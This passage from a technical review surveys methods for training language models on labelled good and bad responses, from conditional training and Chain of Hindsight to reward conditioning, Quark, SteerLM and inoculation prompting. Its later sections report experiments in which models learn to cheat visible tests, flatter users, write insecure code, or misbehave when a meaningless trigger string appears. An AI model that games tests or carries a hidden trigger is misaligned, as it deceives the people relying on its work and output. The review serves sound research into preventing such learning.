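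They also compared the model's internal representations of conversations from the two sources. The representations formed separate groups in OpenChat but overlapped in the model trained by ordinary SFT. This is weaker evidence that the model had learned about quality, because each representation was an average over all the conversation's tokens. If those tokens included the labels, the labels alone could have separated the groups.

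A language model also acted as judge in all the comparisons above, and it may favour answers that resemble its own. The main judge was GPT-4, and the good label marked GPT-4's responses. Wang and colleagues repeated AlpacaEval with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges, and OpenChat still ranked first among the open models of its size. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions with known answers, OpenChat scored 36.4%, against 35.0% for Llama 2 before fine-tuning. The other fine-tuned models scored below Llama 2. These checks make it unlikely that judge bias explains the whole result, but they cover only the finished model, not the versions without labels or weights.

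OpenChat's "bad" data were also only weaker answers from GPT-3.5, and imitating some of them does a model little harm. The result therefore shows how to combine good and mediocre answers, but it provides much less evidence about responses like B, which are wrong, or C, which are abusive.

### Agents that learn from failed attempts

Experiments with agents test what models learn from responses that are actually wrong. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a calculator or a search engine. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 school mathematics problems three times each. About 9,000 attempts succeeded and about 12,000 failed. The model failed all three attempts on about 2,000 of the problems.

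They added a sentence to each problem that asked for a solution that answers it correctly or, for the failed attempts, incorrectly. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on 2,000 or 5,000 successes together with 10,000 failures, and always asked for correct solutions in the test. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Successes | Successes only | With unlabelled failures | With labelled failures |
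|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7B | 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13B | 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13B | 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

The failures helped most when the model was small and successes were scarce, as the shared-parameters explanation predicts. In that case, unlabelled failures raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and labelling them added only 1.2 more. With the larger model and 5,000 successes, unlabelled failures lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Labelling them prevented this loss and produced a gain of 0.5 points.

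Some of the benefit may come from longer training. All the models made two passes over their data in batches of 64, so the model trained on 2,000 successes alone received about 63 updates. Adding 10,000 failures raised this to 375. Comparing labelled with unlabelled failures is the better measure of what the labels add, because both models trained on the same number of examples.

*NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, held the number of failures at 10,000 and reduced the successes from 5,000 to 500. The failures helped more as successes became scarcer. In a separate comparison with other methods, training on successes alone gave 51.0% on the mathematics problems. Including unlabelled failures raised this to 54.9%, and adding labels raised it to 55.9%, so most of the gain again came from the additional text.

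The labels added more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With 1,000 successes and 500 failures, Wang, Li and colleagues raised the 7B model's accuracy from 55.4% to 62.4% without labels and to 65.8% with them. This may be because labelling a yes-or-no answer as wrong shows which answer is right. In most tasks, ruling out one answer still leaves many others.

They also tested whether the meaning of the labels matters. They compared "correct" and "incorrect", the same words swapped so that successes were labelled "incorrect", "good" and "bad", the letters A and B, and two random strings. Accuracy ranged only from 63.2% to 64.0%, and the random strings did best. The model evidently learned what each label meant from the responses that followed it. A developer can therefore choose almost any pair of labels, at least when there are thousands of examples. With only a few dozen examples,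 ordinary words might help because the model has less chance to learn a new meaning.

A model that separated the labels perfectly would have a tool-use error rate no higher than that of the successful attempts it learned from. About 4.0% of tool calls in the successful attempts contained errors, compared with 15.3% across the training data once failures were included. The trained 7B model made errors in 3.6% of its calls if it had seen only successes, 10.5% if it had also seen unlabelled failures, and 7.9% if the failures were labelled. Labelling therefore removed more than a third of the increase caused by adding failures. The model trained with labels still solved more problems than the one trained only on successes, because its better reasoning outweighed the extra errors.

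The source of the failures mattered more than the labels. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, training on the labelled failures reduced accuracy from 55.9% to 52.7% with 2,000 successes, and from 64.2% to 58.0% with 5,000. If the model had fitted the data perfectly, labelling these failures as bad would have kept them from lowering accuracy.

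Even good failures could not fully replace successes. As Wang, Li and colleagues added more failures to a training set of 2,000 successes, the model got better at predicting successful attempts it had not seen, but it levelled off well short of a model trained on 4,000 successes. The failures must lack some of what successes teach, such as how to complete the final steps correctly.

Splitting the failures into two groups by how much of the correct answer they contained also helped slightly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the 7B model gave exactly the right answer 28.8% of the time with one label for all failures and 29.8% with two. Numerical scores extend this idea to many levels of quality.

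### How much does wrong reasoning teach without a label?

The agent experiments suggest that much of the value comes from the failed attempts themselves. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training models entirely on wrong answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, write solutions to mathematics problems, then sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the known one. They used SFT to train other models on either the correct or the incorrect solutions, in equal amounts. None of the training data had quality labels.

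The table shows average accuracy for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Mathematics | General reasoning | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Correct solutions | 53.5% | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Incorrect solutions | 53.5% | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Both | 52.7% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

Models trained on the incorrect solutions learned as much mathematics as those trained on the correct ones, and improved more at other kinds of reasoning. Tian and colleagues argue that incorrect solutions still contain many valid steps and are more varied than correct ones, which would make it harder for a model to memorize a few standard solutions. They found that models trained on incorrect solutions learned more gradually and gave more varied responses.

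The advantage was less consistent when the training questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on correct reasoning then produced better general reasoning in all four Qwen models. In the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on mathematics was almost identical after training on correct reasoning (65.8%) and incorrect reasoning (65.7%).

It is also unclear how bad the wrong solutions were. Tian and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the mistakes, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System". If the name refers to faults in the answer checking, many of these solutions may have been correct. Even if they were all wrong, they came from a model that reasons well, and a student model can learn its methods from them. This agrees with the difference between GPT-3.5's failures and Llama's in the agent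 experiments.

A stronger starting model may have less to gain. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) first improved three models with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They then tried SFT on unlabelled wrong reasoning, following Tian and colleagues, and several forms of DPO. The only method that beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models was DPO with specially generated, plausible wrong solutions as the rejected responses. None of the methods labelled the same solutions as good or bad, so the comparison doesn't show whether labels would have helped.

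### Chain of Hindsight: good and bad answers side by side

A control token describes one response at a time. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel put a good and a bad response to the same prompt into a single training sequence and described each in words. A sequence might contain a question, then "Bad" followed by a poor answer, then "Good" followed by a better one. Other sequences put the better answer first. When the model is used, it receives only the prompt and a positive description, such as "Good".

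When the bad answer comes before the good one, the model learns p(good answer | prompt, bad answer), which it can't learn from data with the bad answers filtered out. If the two answers differ by a single step, the model can predict most of the good answer from the bad one, so training concentrates on the step that needs to change.

The same similarity also lets the model reduce its loss by copying most of the earlier answer without learning how to solve the task. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0–5% of the earlier tokens during training. They excluded the descriptions from the loss because training on them made the model's responses worse, and they continued to train on some of the pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

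Their data consisted of pairwise comparisons of summaries, dialogues and answers to questions. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and models from the OPT family, and hired 75 people to compare the results. The table shows how often the raters preferred each method, averaged over the criteria for each task. The remaining comparisons were ties. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy with scores from a learned reward model:

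| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: other method preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: other method preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Conditional training | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| SFT with unlikelihood loss | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

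Conditional training came slightly closer to Chain of Hindsight than SFT did on both tasks. This suggests that single labels helped a little and showing both answers together helped more. But the raters did not compare conditional training with SFT directly, so the size of the benefit from labels alone is uncertain.

Pairwise labels may also explain why single labels helped so little, since the better of two responses can still be wrong. If a developer draws random pairs from the three-response example and discards pairs of identical responses, A wins every comparison that includes it, but B wins against C. The winning responses would be 78% A and 22% B, so a perfectly fitted model with a single "good" token would give the wrong answer, B, more than a fifth of the time. Placing both answers in one sequence shows the model what each "good" response is better than, but when the model is used,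 there is no second answer to compare with.

The detailed descriptions contributed little. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a plain good or bad label, raters judged 74% of the summaries to be ties, and preferred the detailed version in about 15% of cases and the plain version in about 11%. This fits the result that random strings worked as labels for agents.

Chain of Hindsight needs a model that is capable enough to use the comparison. On summaries, it did slightly worse than SFT with small models but outperformed it with larger ones. It also needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt, so it is hard to use when a model consistently succeeds or consistently fails on each problem. Wang, Han and colleagues found no advantage on their mathematics problems, where it scored 50.1%, compared with 51.0% for SFT on successes. On HotpotQA, it did slightly better, with 28.6% of answers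 exactly right compared with 27.8% for SFT.

### Bad answers in the model's context

Developers who show a model its failures need to make sure that it does not repeat them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on tool use and program repair. Seeing a record of an action that had just failed, together with the error message, made all six more likely to repeat that action. When they chose from a fixed set of actions, the average probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

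The exact wording of the failed action caused most of the problem. The effect shrank by 76% when Gumaan replaced that wording with a description of what had gone wrong. These models had no special training to use failures, so the experiment does not show that Chain of Hindsight has the same fault. The result shows why the copying problem matters, and it may help explain why small models gained little from seeing bad answers. Chain of Hindsight avoids this danger by leaving out the bad answer when the trained model is used.

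*ReflectRL* (2026) describes a more recent way to train a model with failed attempts so that it can later answer without seeing them. At first, the model reads a stronger model's failed attempt and reflects on it before solving the problem. As reinforcement learning continues, the model tries to solve more of the problems directly, which is how people will use it after training. The stronger model's failures produced the largest gains, the model's own failures helped only a little, and a weaker model's failures made it worse.

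## Can a model be asked for a higher score than its data usually show?

Reward conditioning is conditional training with a numerical score, r, in place of the good or bad label, so the loss becomes

loss = −log π(y | x, r).

When people use the trained model, a high score takes the place of the good token.

In the three-response example, a model that fits the records perfectly gives the sound response A when asked for 1, the plausible but wrong response B when asked for 0 and the abusive response C when asked for −1. In general, Bayes' rule gives

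π(y | x, r) = μ(y | x) · p(r | x, y) / p(r | x),

where μ is again the behaviour policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this formula to train agents that have several goals at once. As with a good label, asking for the highest score in the data gives the same policy as filtering out everything below it. But a user can also ask for 0.5 or 2, which no record has, and the result then depends on how the model generalizes.

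### The decision transformer

Researchers proposed reward conditioning in 2019 for agents that learn by trial and error. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied it to fixed datasets using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wrote each recorded game as a repeating sequence of the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken, and trained the network to predict the actions.

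The trained network was given a target score for the whole game, and each reward was subtracted from the target as the agent earned it. An agent asked for 10 points is asked for 7 once it has earned 3. A chatbot's response usually gets one score at the end, so the target stays the same from the first token to the last.

Chen and colleagues compared this with filtering, by imitating only the top-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. On simulated robots, where data were plentiful, the decision transformer averaged 56.1 and imitation of the top 10% averaged 56.7. The results differed on four Atari games, for which they used only 1% of the available recordings. A score of 100 matches a professional player, and 0 matches random play:

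| Game | Decision transformer | Imitating all the data | Imitating the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

With so little data, filtering did worse than no filtering, while reward conditioning beat plain imitation on three of the four games. The network evidently learned something from poor play that helped it play well. The averages come from only three runs, and the Breakout scores varied widely between them.

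### Scores between and beyond those in the data

A model that has seen scores of 0.4 and 0.8 may be able to interpolate, giving a response worth 0.6 when asked. Extrapolating, or giving a response better than any in the data, is harder. Chen and colleagues tested both by varying the requested score. Achieved scores rose with requested scores on every task, and the two matched almost exactly on Pong and two of the robot tasks. On Seaquest, the decision transformer could also exceed the best game in its data. However, its average score was only 2.5 on a scale where a professional scores 100, so there was a lot of room to improve on the data.

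Which scores a user can request depends on how the developer gives the score to the model. The decision transformer uses a learned formula to convert the score into an input, so a user can request any number. If the developer instead uses a separate token for each score band, a user can't request a band above the top one because it has no token.

Extrapolation also depends on whether the scores show a trend. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the recorded responses get each step right half the time. About one response in a million gets all 20 right, and the best of 10,000 would probably get 18. If the score counts correct steps, the model can learn that higher scores go with fewer mistakes, and a request for 20 continues that pattern. If the score is 1 for a perfect response and 0 otherwise, every record has a score of 0, so there is no pattern to continue.

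Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, found a similar contrast in a simulation. They recorded a point moving at random on a plane with a goal in the middle. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, reward-conditioned networks learned to reach it. In another version, each step at the goal added 1 to the total reward and each step in a ring around it subtracted 1. Almost every path that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal, so the data held few, if any, paths with a positive total, and the networks never learned to achieve one.

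They also showed that reward conditioning cannot, in general, combine the good parts of different records. Suppose one agent finds the right document but misreads it and scores 0, while another starts with the document open, reads it correctly and scores 1. A method that estimates the value of each step can learn that finding the document is worthwhile, because an agent that has it can succeed. A reward-conditioned model's training data includes the search only in an attempt that scored 0, so requesting a score of 1 does not make the model more likely to search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem the central limitation of decision transformers.

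### Quark: sampling again and again

A developer who can score new responses does not have to rely on the best ones in a fixed dataset. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied reward conditioning to language models in a loop. They started with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and an automatic scorer, then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the scorer rates it. The responses join a growing pool.
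2. Software sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own token.
3. The model trains on responses from all the quantiles, each preceded by its token.
4. The model writes new responses with the top quantile's token before each prompt, and the cycle begins again.

For a response y from quantile k, the loss is

loss = −log π(y | x, r_k) + β · Σ KL(π₀, π),

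where r_k is the quantile's token and π₀ is the original model. The sum is a KL penalty that compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in the response.

Repeated rounds can move the model toward higher scores because the quantiles are relative to the current pool. With five quantiles, the top token stands for the best fifth of the pool. Given this token, a perfectly fitted model is five times as likely as before to produce each response in that fifth. Suppose the best possible response starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If each round used only fresh samples, its probability would rise to 1 in 2,000 after one round and to 31% after five. Quark keeps its old samples, so the real increase is slower. With a fixed dataset, a developer could ask for the top 0.01% at once, but the data might contain few such responses or none.

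In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic, using five quantiles and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, as the scorer. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Perplexity measures how unexpected a larger model finds the text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. For comparison, the table includes the reinforcement learning method PPO:

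| Model | Toxic, prompts like those in training | Toxic, story-writing prompts | Perplexity, prompts like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

The same classifier scored the text in both training and testing, so the human ratings are an important check. Raters confirmed that Quark had made GPT-2 less toxic. On prompts like those in training, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of pairs and more toxic in another 12%, so Quark's small lead over PPO may reflect only how the classifier scores text.

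Quark also raised the share of positive continuations of negative prompts from 0% to 46.6%, while PPO raised it to 43.1%. On a third task, reducing repetition, raters gave Quark a lower overall score than unlikelihood loss (2.77 against 3.00), but they gave a combination of the two 3.87. These were small models by current standards.

Lu and colleagues then changed the way they sampled and trained. In the table, diversity measures how many different three-word sequences the text contains for its length:

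| Source of new samples | Quantiles used in training | Toxic | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Original model | All | 18.3% | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Current model, top token | Top only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no tokens | Top only | 14.6% | 14.2 | 0.77 |

The second row is close to reward conditioning on a fixed dataset, since all the samples came from the original model. This method made the model much less toxic, but sampling from the model as it improved removed about four-fifths of the remaining toxicity.

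When Lu and colleagues discarded the lower quantiles (third row), toxicity fell further, but the text became less fluent and much less varied. The worse samples therefore seem to have helped preserve the model's general ability to write. Part of the effect may come from training on only a fifth as many samples, which the researchers suspect led to overfitting.

The last row is hard to explain. A token that never changes carries no information about quality, so removing it should have made little difference. The large gap between the last two rows suggests that some other feature of the training affected the results.

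Quark has another weakness when prompts vary in difficulty. It sorts all responses together, so a response can reach the top quantile because its prompt was harmless, while a careful response to a provocative prompt ranks lower. Ranking the responses to each prompt separately would avoid this but require several samples per prompt.

### SteerLM: several scores at once

One score can't distinguish a dull but accurate answer from a funny but useless one. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) conditioned on seven scores from 0 to 9, for quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness, written as ordinary text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0".

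They first trained a model on human ratings to predict the seven scores, then used it to score the responses in several datasets. Next, they trained a second model to write each response given its prompt and scores. Finally, they asked the second model for responses with a quality score of 9, scored those responses, and trained it again on the results. This step resembles one round of Quark.

Dong and colleagues used a model with 43 billion parameters and had GPT-4 grade its answers to 80 questions. The table shows its total grade as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's as they changed the training:

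| Training | Grade relative to ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SFT on all 48,800 conversations, no scores | 79.7% |
| Human scores added | 96.2% |
| Human scores, only the 3,400 samples rated highest for quality | 98.1% |
| Predicted scores instead of human scores | 102.7% |
| More conversations added | 103.7% |
| Extra round on the model's own responses | 104.2% |

Adding scores produced by far the largest gain, 16.5 points. But training on only the best samples did slightly better than training on everything with human scores, so these results do not show that the model benefited from the bad responses. The scores may have helped mainly because they let the model distinguish good responses from bad ones. The extra round added only half a point, which is too little to show an improvement on a test of 80 questions. GPT-4 may also have favoured SteerLM for its longer answers, although human raters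 also preferred SteerLM's answers to ChatGPT-3.5's, by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did.

Dong and colleagues tested interpolation in text directly with SteerLM. They gave the model 100 provocative prompts and requested toxicity levels of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The average toxicity score from Perspective API rose from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, with more than half of the increase between levels 0 and 3. A user can therefore expect a higher setting to produce more of an attribute, but not in proportion to the number.

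*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's original training does not check whether responses have the requested scores. It describes SteerLM 2.0, which samples several responses to each request and trains the model towards the distribution that the score predictor implies. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a modified version of the original SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from and reached a very high perplexity. Quark's KL penalty is meant to prevent such drift.

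Developers have continued to use the method. NVIDIA included instructions for SteerLM 2.0 in version 25.02 of its training toolkit. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trained a SteerLM-style model on 361,018 conversations as a baseline for a newer way to control language models.

### When a high score is luck

All the calculations so far assumed that each response always gets the same score. Suppose instead that raters always give A 0.6, because it is sound but dull, and always give C 0. B fools three raters in ten, who give it 1.0, while the other seven give it 0. B's average is 0.3, half of A's. But every record with a score of 1.0 is a copy of B, so a perfectly fitted model asked for 1.0 always gives B:

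| Method | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all records | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Reward conditioning, request 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Reward conditioning, request 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Filtering, threshold 0.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.49 |
| RWR, β = 0.25 | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.37 |

Asking for the highest score gives a worse result than imitating all the data. Filtering and reward-weighted regression (RWR) have the same weakness, since both favour a response that occasionally gets a very high score. A filter that keeps only scores of 1.0 would also leave only B. Repeating the process, as Quark does, would make the result worse. B makes up 90% of the top fifth of these records, and it would make up all of it in the next round if that round used only fresh samples.

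Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a reward-conditioned policy can fall short of the requested score:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Here ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual outcome, α is the share of the data with the requested score, and H is the number of steps. The limit assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. If actions never have unusual outcomes, ε is zero and the policy achieves any score that occurs in the data. Otherwise, rare scores are the riskiest to request, because luck may account for most of them.

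In the example, the user can avoid the problem by asking for 0.6, but this doesn't always work. Suppose a good response succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the data, while a bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each accounts for half of the successes, so a model asked for success produces them equally often and succeeds only half the time. The user can't fix this by requesting a different score, because the only other one is failure.

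More data does not help either. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) trained agents to play a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. A reward-conditioned agent won about 60% of its games at best, and giving it 20 times as much data made no difference.

Language models face less of this problem than game players do, because they choose every token they write. An automatic classifier such as the one in Quark should also give the same text the same score each time. Luck still affects the score when raters disagree, when an agent's tools fail at random, or when the outcome of a conversation depends on what the user says next. It can also affect the score when the model can't answer a question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. A blind guess among four options averages only 0.25,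 but asking for a perfect score encourages the model to guess, because only a lucky guess can earn 1 on a question it can't answer.

One fix is to condition on the average score that a kind of behaviour earns. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, first learns to sort the recorded games into groups, so that a game's group indicates how the agent acted but doesn't help predict random events. It then labels each game with its group's average score and trains a decision transformer on these labels. The resulting agent won about 81% of its games of 2048. ESPER needs a model that can predict how the environment responds, which may be hard to build when the environment is a person in conversation.

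If ratings are noisy, a developer can collect several for each response and average them. If five raters scored each copy of B, about 3% of the copies would still average 0.8 or more. A never averages more than 0.6, so a model asked for 0.8 would still produce B. The developer therefore needs to collect many ratings per response or ask for a lower score.

A model that predicts scores can pool ratings from many similar responses. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is why predicted scores worked better than human ones in SteerLM. But their predictor outputs the most likely score, which may differ from the average. If B fooled six raters in ten, its most likely score would be 1.0 and its average 0.6, so the predictor would rank it above a response that always scored 0.8. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would rank the two correctly.

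## Does a labelled bad response still teach the bad behaviour?

Conditional training teaches the model to write bad responses and relies on a label to stop it from writing them in ordinary use. The agent experiments showed some leakage, since models trained on labelled failures made more tool errors than models trained only on successes. Two lines of research from 2025 seem to conflict on how serious this leakage can be. In one, attaching warnings to bad examples made little difference. In the other, models trained on bad examples mostly behaved well afterwards because the training prompts had asked for the bad behaviour.

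### Insecure code with a warning attached

Programming guides often show unsafe code with a note telling readers not to copy it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested whether a language model would learn to avoid such code.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. One training set presented insecure code as correct, and another wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". A third described the vulnerabilities in prose, and a fourth only mentioned them in passing, for example in fiction about hacking. Each set also contained clean code, which was meant to make up most of the data. Enkhbayar then gave the models new requests for database queries, file operations and login code, and counted the outputs that contained a vulnerability:

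| Training data | Insecure outputs | Outputs containing warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar does not give the number of outputs. The rates of insecure code are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each model may have produced only 30 outputs. In that case, the warnings could have reduced insecure code by 25 percentage points without the test reliably detecting it. But the warnings clearly did not stop the model from learning to write insecure code, since the rate was 76.7% after fine-tuning, far above the 16.7% before.

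The last column suggests why. The model wrote the warnings itself, so they must have been part of the text it learned to produce. Conditional training avoids this by keeping the label in the input. If a developer instead wrote a warning into every copy of B and C in the three-response example, a model that matched the data would give a warning and then a bad response 70% of the time.

Every output contained a warning, which is also odd because most of the training data was clean code. The clean code may have answered other kinds of requests, leaving the model with few examples of a secure login page or database query.

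Enkhbayar looked for an explanation inside a different model, Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature associated with running code had an activation of 150–180 for insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 for secure code. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity for unwarned insecure code also recognized the warned code every time. Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents describing a vulnerability and creating one in the same way. But the warned and unwarned examples both contained insecure code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both, even if the model distinguishes warned code from unwarned code.

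Most attempts to repair the trained model failed. Telling it to write secure code or act as a security expert had no effect, and switching off four of the suspect features while it wrote left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning with the features held at zero, so that the model had to learn without them, reduced the rate to 0% with a modest loss of general coding ability. A prompt telling the model that its training might be compromised also reduced the rate to 0%, but Enkhbayar considers this impractical because the developer must already know about the problem and the model may start refusing harmless requests.

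### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad responses unchanged but adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The developer leaves this request out when people use the model. Two groups developed the method at the same time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried the technique on harmless traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 answers to mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version, they added the instruction "You always respond in Spanish" to every training prompt. When they tested this model with a request to be helpful and concise instead, it had learned to use capitals without adopting Spanish. It answered in English capitals 75% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained without the instruction. Without the request to be concise, the figure was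 only 35%.

A developer would want the same kind of selective learning from B. The method also worked when the wanted and unwanted traits were in different responses. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on an equal mixture of Spanish and French answers, and it then used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added a request for Spanish to only the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French when a prompt didn't include that request.

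Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four bad habits, with at least five training runs in most cases:

- Qwen2-7B learned from programs that passed a visible test by returning the expected answer instead of solving the problem.
- Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores.
- Gemma 2B learned from mathematics answers that always agreed with the user.
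- Another copy of Qwen2-7B learned from persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit.

Most of the prompts that described the bad habit reduced it. With two of the four prompts for the programming task, the model produced more correct solutions than before fine-tuning, although every program in the training data cheated. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned syntax and instruction-following from the programs without adopting the cheating. A developer can put the same request before every response, so the method needs no labels for individual responses. Requesting bad behaviour before clean data caused no significant loss on the main tasks, but it made the model trained on Reddit replies worse at following instructions.

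### Why the request has to make the bad response likely

Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for how the method works:

change in the trait without the request = k · (level in the data − level produced by the request before training).

The first quantity in the brackets is how often the training data show the trait, and the second is how often the model already shows it when asked. The factor k measures how much of what the model learns from prompts with the request carries over to prompts without it, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

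Suppose a model gives bad responses 10% of the time and a developer trains it on data in which 70% of responses are bad. The table shows what happens at k = 1:

| Training prompt | Bad responses to this prompt before training | Bad responses without the request after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated instruction | 10% | 70% |
| Weak request for bad responses | 40% | 40% |
| Strong request for bad responses | 70% | 10% |

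With the strong request, the model's responses already match the data, so training has nothing to change. The model has to learn the whole difference between its responses and the data when the instruction is unrelated.

The experiments partly support the formula. For each prompt, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly it produced the bad behaviour before training and how well it prevented that behaviour afterwards. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit replies, 0.57 for agreeing with users, and 0.57 for a larger model, Mixtral, trained on cheating programs. However, none of the prompts made Qwen2-7B cheat before training, and several still worked well at preventing cheating afterwards. The model may have learned to follow the request early in training, which the formula does not take into account.

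Tan and colleagues showed that a request can get its meaning from earlier training. They first taught a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in the prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same prompt did not prevent the model from answering in German as Bob.

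Part of the benefit may come from using a fixed prompt in training and omitting it later. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing elsewhere. In the formula, this means a lower k. At k = 0.5, the unrelated instruction in the example would leave the bad-response rate at 40% instead of 70%. But a lower k also makes the model show less of what the developer wanted it to learn. Riché and Warncke report that varying the prompt's wording sometimes restored these good traits but often weakened the suppression of the bad ones.

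Asking for a bad trait during training can also suppress a good trait that usually accompanies it. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from learning either trait. When the responses were brief and playful, asking for brevity did little to keep the model from learning playfulness.

### Do the two results conflict?

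The experiments differ in where the label appears, what it means and which good responses accompany the bad ones:

| Bad responses in training | Good responses in training | Test prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with warnings in the text | Clean code, no warnings | No label | Insecure code 76.7% of the time |
| Failed agent attempts, with a request for an incorrect solution | Successful attempts, with a request for a correct solution | Request for a correct solution | Fewer tool errors than with unlabelled failures, but more than with no failures |
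| Spanish answers, with a request for Spanish | French answers, no request | No request | French |
| Insecure code, with a meaningless string in the prompt | None | No string | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
| Insecure code, with a meaningless string in the prompt | Secure code, no string | No string | No sign of harmful answers to unrelated questions |

The last two rows, both from Tan and colleagues, suggest that good examples matter most when the label has no meaning. After training on 6,000 insecure programs with the string and 6,000 secure ones without it, the model misbehaved only when it saw the string. The string did not work as a label when all the programs were insecure, since the model had no examples of what to do without it. The comparison is imperfect because one experiment put the string in the user's message and the other put it in the system prompt, a separate instruction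 placed before the conversation. Still, the result fits the agent experiments, where random strings worked as labels because successes and failures had different strings.

A meaningful request can work without good examples because the model already associates it with the bad behaviour. A warning in the response has no such effect because the model must learn to write both the warning and the code. Neither study tested moving the warnings from the response to the prompt. Before training, a model that obeys the prompt "Do not write insecure code" is less likely to write such code, so the formula predicts that training with this warning would have to change the model more.

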